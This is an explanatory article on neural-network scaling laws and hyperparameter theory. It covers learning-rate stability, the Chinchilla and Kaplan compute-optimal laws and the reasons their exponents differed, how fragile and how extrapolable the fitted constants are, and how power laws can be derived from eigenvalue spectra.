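# Scaling laws and theories of hyperparameters as ways to simplify the study of neural-network training

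## Training, its settings and what separating them means

Scaling laws and theories of hyperparameters both describe a neural network's training without tracking each weight. A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that relates the network's error to its size, the amount of training data or the computation used to train it. A theory of hyperparameters explains how settings of the training procedure, such as the step size, affect the result. Researchers want both because large networks are expensive to train and their training depends on many settings at once, so nobody can try every combination.

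A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) describes it as a recipe for computing a function out of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of incoming signals and responds according to a threshold. Neurons are arranged side by side in layers. The number of neurons in a layer is the network's width, and the number of layers is its depth.

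Training begins from random weights and adjusts them until the outputs come close to the wanted ones on a set of examples. The loss L(θ) measures the remaining gap, averaged over the examples, and test loss is the same average over data that the network did not train on. To lower the loss, gradient descent computes the gradient ∇L(θ), which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows, and then takes a step the other way:

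θ(next) = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The number η is the learning rate. Full-batch training computes the gradient over the whole dataset. This takes too much compute when the dataset is large, so practitioners usually average the gradient over a random minibatch of B examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The minibatch gradient equals the full gradient plus noise whose variance is proportional to 1/B.

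Most language models are trained with a descendant of Adam, the rule that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014). For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, corrects both for having started at zero, and moves the weight by η·m/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Two decay rates, with suggested values of 0.9 and 0.999, set how far back the averages reach. If every gradient grows tenfold, m and √v both grow tenfold and the step stays the same, so η roughly caps how far a weight can move in one step. A learning rate of 0.01 is therefore close to the size of the step itself under Adam, whereas plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by it. The common variant AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks each weight by subtracting ηλ times its value at each step, where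 λ is the weight-decay coefficient.

A hyperparameter is a setting that the experimenter chooses and the network does not learn. The main ones are the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, the decay rates of the running averages (momentum), the weight decay, the length of training, the scale of the initial weights, and the width and depth of the network.

### Why the settings resist study one at a time

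Changing only the batch size in an experiment also changes how many updates the model gets and how well the learning rate suits them. *Neurograf v1* (2026), an account of a family of Romanian language models, includes a sweep of seven batch sizes from 4 to 256, all at the same learning rate. Batch 64 gave the best result. However, the run at batch 4 made many updates with a learning rate chosen for much larger batches, while the run at batch 256 made comparatively few updates. The paper therefore treats 64 as the best of seven pairs of batch size and learning rate, and makes no claim about batch size by itself.

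The usual remedy is to retune. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a page of tuning advice, distinguishes the "scientific" setting, whose effect one wants to measure, from "nuisance" settings, which one has to retune for each value of the scientific one to make the comparison fair. For example, someone comparing networks of different depths must find a good learning rate for each depth. If a setting is kept fixed instead, the conclusion may hold only for that value. The advice is sound but can require many runs, since trying every combination of five values for each of six settings takes 15,625 runs.

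Without retuning, an experiment can show an improvement that isn't real. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested claims that newer optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. They took a widely copied recipe for a model of 100 million parameters, changed only AdamW's learning rate, and got a speedup of up to 2 times, as large as most of the claimed gains. Copying settings from one optimizer to another was also unfair, since the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, a relative of Adam, and about 0.1 for AdamW. When they tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers with equal care, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speedup fell to about 1.1 times.

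Ordinary settings of a single optimizer also depend on each other. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a stronger weight decay raised both the best learning rate and the number of passes over the data that still helped. Batch size is harder to isolate because changing it changes several other things at once. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) lists gradient noise, the number of steps for a given amount of data, hardware use, and the amount of data over which momentum averages. With a decay rate of 0.9, momentum averages over about ten steps, which is about 1.3 million tokens (word fragments) at a batch size of 128,000 tokens and 20 million at a batch size of 2 million.

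Retuning can prevent confounding, where the effect of a badly chosen setting is mistaken for the effect of another, but it can't remove interaction, where the right answer to a question depends on another setting. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) tuned five optimizers separately at every batch size, on language models that each saw 1.7 billion tokens, and the best optimizer still changed with batch size. SOAP, an optimizer that rescales whole weight matrices, gave the lowest loss at batches from 128,000 to 1 million tokens. At 2 million it came third, 0.021 nats behind the related optimizer Shampoo (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). That gap is small, but larger than SOAP's biggest lead at the smaller batches, which was 0.012 nats.

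### A loss with one curvature

In one simple case the dependence between two quantities is completely understood. Take a single weight x and the loss L(x) = ½Sx², a parabola with its minimum at zero. The curvature S is the second derivative of the loss, and the gradient is Sx. A step of gradient descent then gives

x(next) = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

Every step multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − ηS|, so after t steps the distance is |1 − ηS|^t times its starting value. The learning rate η and the curvature S affect this factor only through their product. The distance shrinks when the factor is below 1, which requires ηS to lie between 0 and 2. For a given learning rate, the threshold curvature is therefore S = 2/η.

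With η = 0.01 the threshold is 200, and a weight that starts at distance 1 behaves as follows.

| Curvature S | ηS | Factor per step | Distance after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.001 |
| 200 | 2.0 | −1 | 1 |
| 250 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 58 |

At S = 150, each step carries the weight past the minimum to a point half as far away on the other side, so it converges. At S = 250, each step also carries it past the minimum, but to a point one and a half times as far away. After ten steps the distance has grown by a factor of about 58, and the loss, which is proportional to the square of the distance, by a factor of more than 3,300.

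Halving the curvature from 150 to 75 and doubling the learning rate to 0.02 leaves the product ηS at 1.5, so the weight visits exactly the same positions. For losses of various curvatures, plotting the outcome against η gives a scatter of points, but plotting it against ηS puts them all on one curve. The best learning rate is 1/S, so it changes with the curvature, while the best value of ηS is always 1.

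*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) extends the same calculation to many weights. The curvatures are then the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and gradient descent runs as a separate one-dimensional problem along each eigenvector. In the paper's example, the curvatures are 20 and 1. A learning rate of 0.09 converges in both directions, while 0.11 converges in the flat direction but diverges in the steep one, where the limit is 2/20 = 0.1. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, therefore limits the learning rate for the whole process. This limit slows progress in the flat direction, where a learning rate of 0.09 removes only 9 per cent of the remaining distance per step.

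The reduction is also less complete than it was with one weight, because each direction now has its own product ηS and no choice of η makes them all equal to 1. Momentum adds another setting, β. For gradient descent with Polyak momentum, which adds to each step a fraction β of the previous one, Cohen and colleagues give the threshold as (2 + 2β)/η. With β = 0.9 and η = 0.01 the threshold is 380, so training at a curvature of 250, which diverged in the table, becomes stable. A real network's loss is not quadratic, and its curvature changes as the weights move. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, networks whose curvature crossed 2/η began to oscillate but did not diverge.

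### Three forms of separation

Separating a setting means describing its effect well enough to study the rest of training without tracking that setting. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the use of the Reynolds number in fluid mechanics. The pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity affect whether flow through a pipe is smooth or turbulent only through this number, which equals density × speed × diameter ÷ viscosity. An engineer who doubles the diameter and halves the speed can expect the same kind of flow. The engineer can predict whether turbulence will occur without solving for the motion of a turbulent fluid, which is extremely hard.

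The product ηS serves this purpose for the parabola. Roberts and Yaida derive a similar number for plain multilayer networks, the ratio of depth to width. When the ratio is close to zero, the neurons hardly interact and the mathematics is simple, but the network does not learn new internal representations of its inputs. When the ratio is small but not negligible, the network does learn them, and its behavior can still be calculated. When the ratio is large, networks that differ only in their random starting weights behave so differently that no useful average description exists.

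For trained networks, separation takes three forms, which ask for different evidence.

A *summary law* expresses the outcome of a training run in terms of a few variables. Simon and colleagues give the example of final test loss, which follows a power law in model size, amount of data and computation within one family of architectures. The law leaves out the billions of individual weights and how they changed during training. It assumes sensible values for the other settings but doesn't specify them, and it can be tested by predicting the outcome of a run outside the range used to fit it.

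*Substitution* replaces the setting with an explicit term in a simpler equation. As the learning rate η shrinks towards zero, gradient descent becomes gradient flow, which moves continuously in the direction of steepest descent and has no learning rate. Learning rates used in practice are too large for this approximation, but according to Simon and colleagues, gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature closely follows the path of several optimizers in full-batch training. The hyperparameters determine the form and strength of the penalty, so one can study the flow and the penalty without tracking individual steps. This equation has to meet a stricter standard than a summary law, because it must reproduce the path as well as the endpoint. No comparable general account exists yet for minibatch training.

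*Rescaling* changes the units of a setting so that its best value stops moving, as the product ηS did. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, warns that the best learning rate can shift by orders of magnitude as a network grows. Experimenters can correct for this by writing the learning rate as η = η₀ × width^c and working out, for each type of layer, the exponent c that keeps the best η₀ constant. They can then find η₀ on a small network and reuse it on a large one. The best-known set of such exponents, together with matching rules for the initial weights, is the maximal update parametrization, or µP. Under a similar rule of thumb for SGD, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps leaves the training path nearly unchanged. A rescaling only has to locate the best setting, so it can succeed without predicting the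 loss.

### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors argued that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, one that will describe the training process, internal representations, final weights and performance of networks. They propose to call it learning mechanics. Roberts and Yaida had argued in 2021 that physics was the right model for such a theory, because thermodynamics began with steam engines, which people had also built before they understood them. The newer paper relies less on one method of calculation than on accumulated results, and lists five lines of evidence: simplified models with exact solutions, limits such as infinite width, simple laws for macroscopic quantities (aggregates over many weights or examples), theories that separate hyperparameters from the rest of training, and behaviour that recurs across very different systems.

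They are optimistic because nothing in training is hidden, which is unusual in a science of something so complicated. The experimenter wrote the update rule and can record every weight, gradient and loss value. The difficulty is the number of interacting parts, and a good choice of aggregate quantities might get around that.

The paper sets seven aims for the theory, which should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. Some of these are easier to check than others. "Predictive" means making quantitative claims that simple, repeatable experiments could refute. "Useful" includes greatly reducing the need to tune hyperparameters, which can be measured in runs saved. Whether theory could remove every hyperparameter, or whether some are irreducible, is one of the paper's open problems. "Humble" means teaching the limits of each result along with the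 result. The paper also answers several objections, including that large language models are too complicated for such a theory and that what matters about a model is its high-level behaviour. Its fourteen authors are not neutral judges of the evidence, since one of them, Jeremy Cohen, was first author of the 2021 study of sharpness.

They acknowledge the main weakness of the search for laws, which is that most macroscopic statistics obey no simple and general law, or at least seem not to until somebody plots them against the right quantity. The parabola shows why this qualification is reasonable, since its scattered outcomes formed a curve only when ηS replaced η on the axis. But the qualification also makes the search hard to refute, because any failure to find a law can be blamed on plotting the wrong quantity. The case for the programme therefore has to rest on the laws that people have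 already found and the range of networks on which they have checked them.

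## Laws for the final loss in model size, data and compute

The best-known summary law predicts a language model's final loss from two numbers, its parameter count N and the number of tokens D that it trains on:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) proposed this formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It is often called the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained to test it. The constant E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters. B/D^β is the penalty for stopping after a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. With α = 0.35, doubling N reduces A/N^α by about a fifth and leaves B/D^β unchanged.

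To fit the five constants, experimenters train a few hundred models with different N and D, then search for the values that bring the logarithm of the predicted loss closest to the logarithm of the measured loss. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the error with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few failed runs don't dominate the fit. They started the search from a grid of initial values because a single search can get stuck in a local minimum.

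Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later refitted the law in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, the law gives the following for Chinchilla and for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used about the same compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
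| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Gopher was too large for its data, and most of its avoidable loss came from the data term. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, and its predicted loss is lower by only about 0.026 nats.

### Splitting a compute budget

Training a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, takes about C = 6ND floating-point operations (FLOPs). For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and computing the gradient costs about twice as much again, which makes six operations. With C fixed, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the law gives

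L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

The size penalty falls as N grows and the data penalty rises. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, and multiplying by N, gives the condition for the lowest loss:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the optimum, then, the size penalty and the data penalty stand in the ratio β to α, so they are nearly equal when the exponents are. Solving for N and D gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

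A larger β favours bigger models, because the data penalty then shrinks quickly as data grows, and extra compute lowers the loss more when used for parameters. The avoidable loss, L − E, falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

The next table puts both sets of published constants into these formulas, at Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs.

| Constants | α | β | Exponent of N | Best N | Best D | Tokens per parameter |
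|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.46 | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.51 | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

According to the original constants, a hundredfold increase in compute should go toward 8 times the parameters and 12 times the data, but according to the refit it should go toward 11 times the parameters and 9 times the data.

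Loss changes little near the optimum. With the refitted constants, halving the model and doubling its data raises the loss by only about 0.005 nats at this budget. This makes the optimum hard to locate by experiment, but it also means that developers can depart from it with little increase in loss. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the popular rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss only for a fixed training budget, and that developers often train a smaller model on far more data because it costs less to run.

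### From learning curves to Chinchilla

Five years before Chinchilla, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu showed in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) that error falls predictably with more data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut datasets for each task into samples of increasing size, each about twice the last. For each sample they searched for the best model size, and in most cases also for the best batch size and learning rate. The error followed a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.07 for word-level language models, 0.13 for translation, and 0.3 for speech and images. Existing theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. If the trends continued, halving the error would take about nine times as much data for images and nearly 40,000 times as much for word-level language models.

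Better architectures lowered the loss curves without making them steeper. For example, two quite different recurrent networks had almost exactly the same exponent on word prediction. But on the largest samples, the measured losses were higher than the power law predicted, and raising the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of the gap. Hestness and colleagues therefore recommended looking for bad settings when losses depart from the power law.

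In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) studied model size, data and compute in transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens. When nothing else limited training, the loss fell as N^(−0.076) with the number of parameters N, and as D^(−0.095) with the number of tokens D. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplied the loss by 0.95. The network's shape mattered much less than its size, and varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. For a fixed compute budget C, they found that the best N grows as C^0.73, so a hundredfold increase in compute would call for 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the data. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

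Kaplan and colleagues knew that their laws had to fail at some scale. The formulas had no floor E, although text has one, and the predicted loss for compute-efficient training would eventually drop below the lowest loss achievable with the training data, which grows only slowly with compute. They estimated that this would happen at around 10¹² parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways. They used complete training curves to pick the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute values, which gave an exponent of 0.50 for N. In the IsoFLOP method, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of various sizes at each, and fitted a parabola to find the best size, which gave 0.49. Fitting the formula for L(N, D) gave 0.46. All three exponents are far below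 0.73 and imply that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with the same amount of compute. Chinchilla had lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts, and did better on most of the question-answering tasks they tried. The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla used AdamW where Gopher had used Adam, and because its larger training set was more likely to contain some of the test text. Hoffmann and colleagues also had only two comparable runs at that scale, and saw signs that the best N was growing more slowly at high compute budgets than a power law predicts. Still, Chinchilla's better results would have been very surprising if the exponent of 0.73 were right.

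### Why the two exponents differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for nearly all their runs, so short runs ended while the learning rate was still high, and their loss was higher than necessary. This explanation was plausible, but nobody had shown that the schedule changed the exponent.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the older result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text, then made one correction at a time. Each row below keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate.

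| Setup | Exponent of N, RefinedWeb | Exponent of N, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

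The last layer of a language model turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute estimate. The omission understates compute by about 10 per cent in a big model, which is harmless, but by about 90 per cent in the smallest models.

Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. Their warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens. At small compute budgets, this was at least as long as the entire best run, so small models had to train on extra tokens to finish warmup. This made the best amount of data too high at small budgets, so it appeared to grow slowly with budget and the best model size appeared to grow fast.

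The batch size caused a similar problem. At half a million tokens per batch, the best small models got only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues chose a batch size and learning rate for each model size, using trends fitted to a sweep over small models. For small batches they also had to raise β₂, the decay rate of Adam's average of squared gradients. The exponent then came out at about 0.5 without learning-rate decay, so the explanation Hoffmann and colleagues proposed accounts for very little of the gap. Decay lowered the loss but hardly changed the best split.

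All the important errors were largest for small models. An error that affects only one end of a logarithmic plot changes the slope of the line, which is the exponent, whereas an error that raises every loss by the same factor does not. In these experiments, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest budgets and made hardly any difference at the largest.

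The curve of best loss against compute did not reveal this problem. It was nearly the same for the uncorrected and fully tuned setups, because the excess loss at small scale happened to offset the undercounted compute. A setup can therefore produce a smooth and accurate loss curve and still lead to the wrong choice of model size.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' parameter counts, which left out the embeddings, the table of vectors that represents the vocabulary. If width and depth grow together, the number of embedding parameters grows in proportion to the width, and the number of other parameters, N, grows as its cube. The total is then N + ωN^(1/3), where ω is about 47,500 for Hoffmann and colleagues' models. The two terms are equal when N is about 10 million, in the middle of the range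 that Kaplan and colleagues studied. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla law over that range and left embeddings out of the parameter count. The exponent relating optimal model size to compute came out as 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. When they trained five tiny models, the exponent was 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

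These accounts agree about counting and the minor role of decay, but they disagree about how much each cause contributed, partly because they start from different numbers. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.88 directly and published 0.73 after correcting for batch size. Porian and colleagues explained the first figure, and also recovered the second (they got 0.717) by combining tuned settings with the old compute count and long warmup. Pearce and Song explained only the second. The largest model Pearce and Song trained had 4.6 million parameters, and Porian and colleagues used about a thousand times as much compute, so their experiments are better evidence about what happened in the original study. Even these experiments don't establish a fixed share for each cause, because applying the corrections in a different order could change the measured effect of each one.

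### The assumption about tuning

The formula L(N, D) has no place for the learning rate, the batch size or the warmup. It makes sense only if L(N, D) is the lowest loss that any settings can reach with N parameters and D tokens:

L(N, D) = minimum over settings h of L(N, D, h)

Every training run in the fit must therefore use settings close to the best ones for its N and D. If the experimenter instead holds h fixed, each measured loss includes an extra penalty that depends on N and D, and the fit absorbs that penalty into A, B, α and β. This is how the settings affected the exponent of 0.73. The effects of N and D can be separated from those of the settings, but this requires a search at every scale or a reliable rule for choosing settings.

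Porian and colleagues tuned their settings for 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, which could have favoured the answer they got. They argue that the effect is small because the original settings already suited higher ratios. With tuned settings, a power law plus a floor fitted the best losses and extrapolated well, whereas the same kind of curve extrapolated poorly for the untuned setups. The loss of a 901-million-parameter model trained with tuned settings at a larger budget also matched the predicted trend.

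The law also does not describe the loss away from the best settings. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) trains a neural network to predict loss from the full list of settings. This is harder than predicting loss at the best settings alone. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), several models that took the settings into account predicted losses better than models that used only N and D, but none was as accurate over all configurations as an ordinary scaling law was at the best ones.

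### How fragile the constants are

Even with well-tuned runs, the fit can be wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula disagreed with the other two methods in the same paper. They calculated that the published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla had used 20. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from the position and colour of each point in a published plot, and left out five outliers with very little data for their model size.

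Two mistakes explained most of the problem. First, the original team averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it found the minimum. One of the lead authors has confirmed this. The early stop also made the result look far too certain. The reported interval for the exponent of N ran from 0.454 to 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. Second, the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the predicted data penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

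The correct constants are still loosely determined. In the refit, B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, because a change in one term can offset a change in another. At 100 billion tokens, the data penalty is 0.30 nats with the original constants and 0.20 with the refitted ones, but the original E is 0.12 lower, so E plus the data penalty is about 2.0 either way. The two sets of constants therefore give nearly the same measurable loss, but they imply optimal numbers of tokens per parameter that differ by a factor of three.

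The floor E is often the least precisely determined part of the law. For a particle-physics model, *Predict before you train* (2026) found that any floor from 0 to about 0.2 was consistent with the data, because a change in β could offset a change in the floor. Leaving the floor out can easily understate the exponents by more than a factor of two, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). This is because, if L − E falls as C^(−γ), the slope of the total loss on a logarithmic plot is only γ(L − E)/L. With the refitted constants, γ is 0.18, but the apparent exponent is 0.07 at a loss of 3 nats and 0.016 at a loss of 2.

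The popular IsoFLOP method avoids fitting all five constants at once, but it can introduce its own bias. Let u be the logarithm of a model's size relative to the best size for its budget. At constant compute, the law's avoidable loss is proportional to e^(−αu)/α + e^(βu)/β, which is symmetric around u = 0 only when α = β. Otherwise, the minimum of a fitted parabola misses the best size. If the experimenter samples the same range of u at every budget, the estimated best size is wrong by the same factor each time, and the exponent relating best size to compute is still correct. If the range changes with the budget, the exponent is wrong too. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) traces extrapolation errors to such designs and finds signs of them in prominent studies, although their exact effect there is hard to measure.

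### How well the laws extrapolate

Developers want these laws mainly for runs that are too expensive to repeat, which lie outside the fitted range. Small errors grow on the way there. *Small-Scale Experiments* works this out for a simple power law fitted as a straight line on logarithmic axes. Its forecast is a weighted sum of the measured log-losses, and the weight on measurement j is

h_j = 1/k + (u_j − ū)(u* − ū) / Σ(u_i − ū)²

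where k is the number of measurements, u_j is the logarithm of the scale of measurement j, ū is the average of these logarithms, and u* is the logarithm of the target scale. Suppose that someone measures the loss at five budgets, each ten times the last, and forecasts it at 100 times the largest. The largest run then has a weight of 1.0 and the smallest a weight of −0.6. If bad tuning makes the smallest model's loss 5 per cent too high, the forecast comes out about 3 per cent too low. Neglecting small models, which are the most sensitive to their settings, therefore makes a large run look better in advance than it will be.

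Adding constants to the formula doesn't reliably improve its predictions for runs outside the fit. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), going from two to three to five constants on the Pythia models cut the error on the fitted runs from 4.7 to 2.7 to 2.1 per cent. The error on runs outside the fit fell with three constants but rose again with five.

Recent tests of the Chinchilla law itself have had mixed results. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the law fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' IsoFLOP runs well when the fit included all of them, but predicted held-out runs less accurately as the gap in compute between them and the fitted runs grew. The clearest numbers come from Delphi, a suite of 88 runs by the Marin community that all used one training recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 of them, at budgets up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, to forecast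 the other seven, the largest of which used 333 times that maximum.

| Forecast | Average error on the seven larger runs (nats) |
|---|---|
| Plain Chinchilla fit | 0.149 |
| Delphi team's earlier forecast | 0.018 |
| Chinchilla fit corrected by a learned model | 0.009 |

An error of 0.149 nats is more than five times the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. This comparison is rough because the losses are on different texts, but a forecast that far off would be little help in choosing between two designs. The other forecasts are much better. The learned model in *Meta Models* predicts the residuals of the Chinchilla fit. Without that fit, its error rises to 0.053, so the law still contributes something. At the largest budget, which had only one run, the corrected forecast was off by 0.032.

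*ArchSpace* (2026) reports a more favourable case for model families based on Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, two current open architectures, with searches over learning rate and batch size. At each budget in the search, the lowest measured loss was within 0.5 per cent of the fitted curve, and larger runs also followed it. The larger runs used the same range of tokens per parameter as the smaller ones, so they did not test whether the curve holds when the balance between N and D changes.

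Part of the remaining error may come from the shape of the formula. The Chinchilla law adds the two penalties, so it predicts that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models. Kaplan and colleagues had used a form in which N and D interact, as do several newer formulas. One of these, Farseer, lets the exponents depend on N, and *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) reproduces the reported result that it extrapolates best to much larger budgets. *Skaling* (2026) compares Farseer, the Chinchilla law and a new formula using the same fitting procedure and near-optimal settings at every N and D, so that differences in accuracy come from the formulas rather than from poor tuning or fitting.

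The best method also depends on the quantity being predicted. In *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of ways to gather and extrapolate such data, the Chinchilla formula consistently predicted loss better than a simple power law, but the simple power law was more robust for predicting the best model size. The Chinchilla formula failed on OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on images and text, because the usual estimate of compute doesn't hold for those models.

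Developers continue to fit these laws to their own pipelines, since the constants don't carry over between recipes. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), a European project fits both the Chinchilla law and the *Skaling* formula to its smaller models and tests them on a held-out 1.7-billion-parameter model. Such a test takes less compute than a full-scale run and can expose a bad fit, but it can't rule out that the curve bends at larger scales. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which extrapolates similar curves to compare older and newer training methods, tuning, the choice of loss floor and the dataset probably cause more uncertainty than the fitting procedure.

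## Where the scaling exponents come from

Fitting a scaling law measures its exponents but does not explain them. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the data penalty falls as D^(−0.37), and the exponent could come from the text, the architecture or the optimizer. If the text alone sets it, researchers can study the effect of data without tracking the training method, and a better optimizer reduces the data needed by the same proportion at every scale. If the optimizer changes the exponent, that proportion grows or shrinks as the data increases, and a law fitted with one optimizer gives wrong forecasts for another.

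### A power law from a spectrum

Linear regression is the simplest model in which one can derive a power law. Its loss is quadratic, so each eigenvector, or mode, again trains separately. Number the modes from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Suppose that mode k has eigenvalue k^(−a) and that it holds an amount k^(−b) of the loss at the start. Under gradient flow with learning rate η, the distance to the minimum in mode k shrinks as exp(−ηt·k^(−a)) over time t. Squaring this factor and adding up the modes gives the total loss:

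L(t) = Σ k^(−b) · exp(−2ηt·k^(−a))

The exponential is almost 0 for early modes and almost 1 for late ones. The change happens around k* = (2ηt)^(1/a). Modes well before k* are finished and modes well after it have hardly moved, so the remaining loss is roughly the sum over the later modes:

L ≈ Σ (k > k*) k^(−b) ≈ k*^(−(b−1))/(b−1) ∝ (ηt)^(−(b−1)/a)

If a = 1.5 and b = 1.3, the exponent is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. Learning ten times as many modes takes 10^1.5, or about 32, times as much training and halves the loss. Treating k* as a sharp boundary overstates the remaining loss by about 9 per cent but gives the right exponent. Each mode decays exponentially, and the power law appears only in their sum because the modes decay at very different rates, with mode 1,000 taking about 32,000 times as long as mode 1.

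The loss depends on the learning rate η and the time t only through their product ηt. Halving η and doubling t leaves the loss unchanged, so the learning rate has no effect on this exponent. In *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) extend the calculation to learning rates that change by measuring time as the sum of all learning rates so far.

### Finite models, finite data and changing features

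A model that contains only the first N modes can never remove the loss held by the others, which is proportional to N^(−(b−1)), or N^(−0.3) in the example. Together the two effects give

L ≈ E + A/N^0.3 + B/(ηt)^0.2

This sum has the same form as the Chinchilla law, and both of its exponents come from one spectrum. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues derive it for gradient descent in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) and show that it stops holding once training reaches the last of the N modes. The time term then falls exponentially, and the loss settles at the level set by N. With 1,000 modes, this happens at around ηt = 16,000.

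If compute C is proportional to N times t, it is best to enlarge the model just fast enough to keep up with k*. N then grows as C^0.4, t grows as C^0.6, and the avoidable loss falls as C^(−0.12).

In this model, the data exponent depends on the training procedure as well as the data. In a single pass, every step takes new examples, so D is proportional to t and the exponent is 0.2. With many passes over a small dataset, D examples can determine only about D coefficients, and without label noise the loss falls roughly as D^(−0.3). In Li and colleagues' analysis, minibatch noise lowers the example's data exponent to 0.17 if the learning rate stays constant, and suitable decay restores it to 0.2. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) had already analysed models of this kind under gradient flow, and Paquette and colleagues (2024) under SGD with a constant learning rate.

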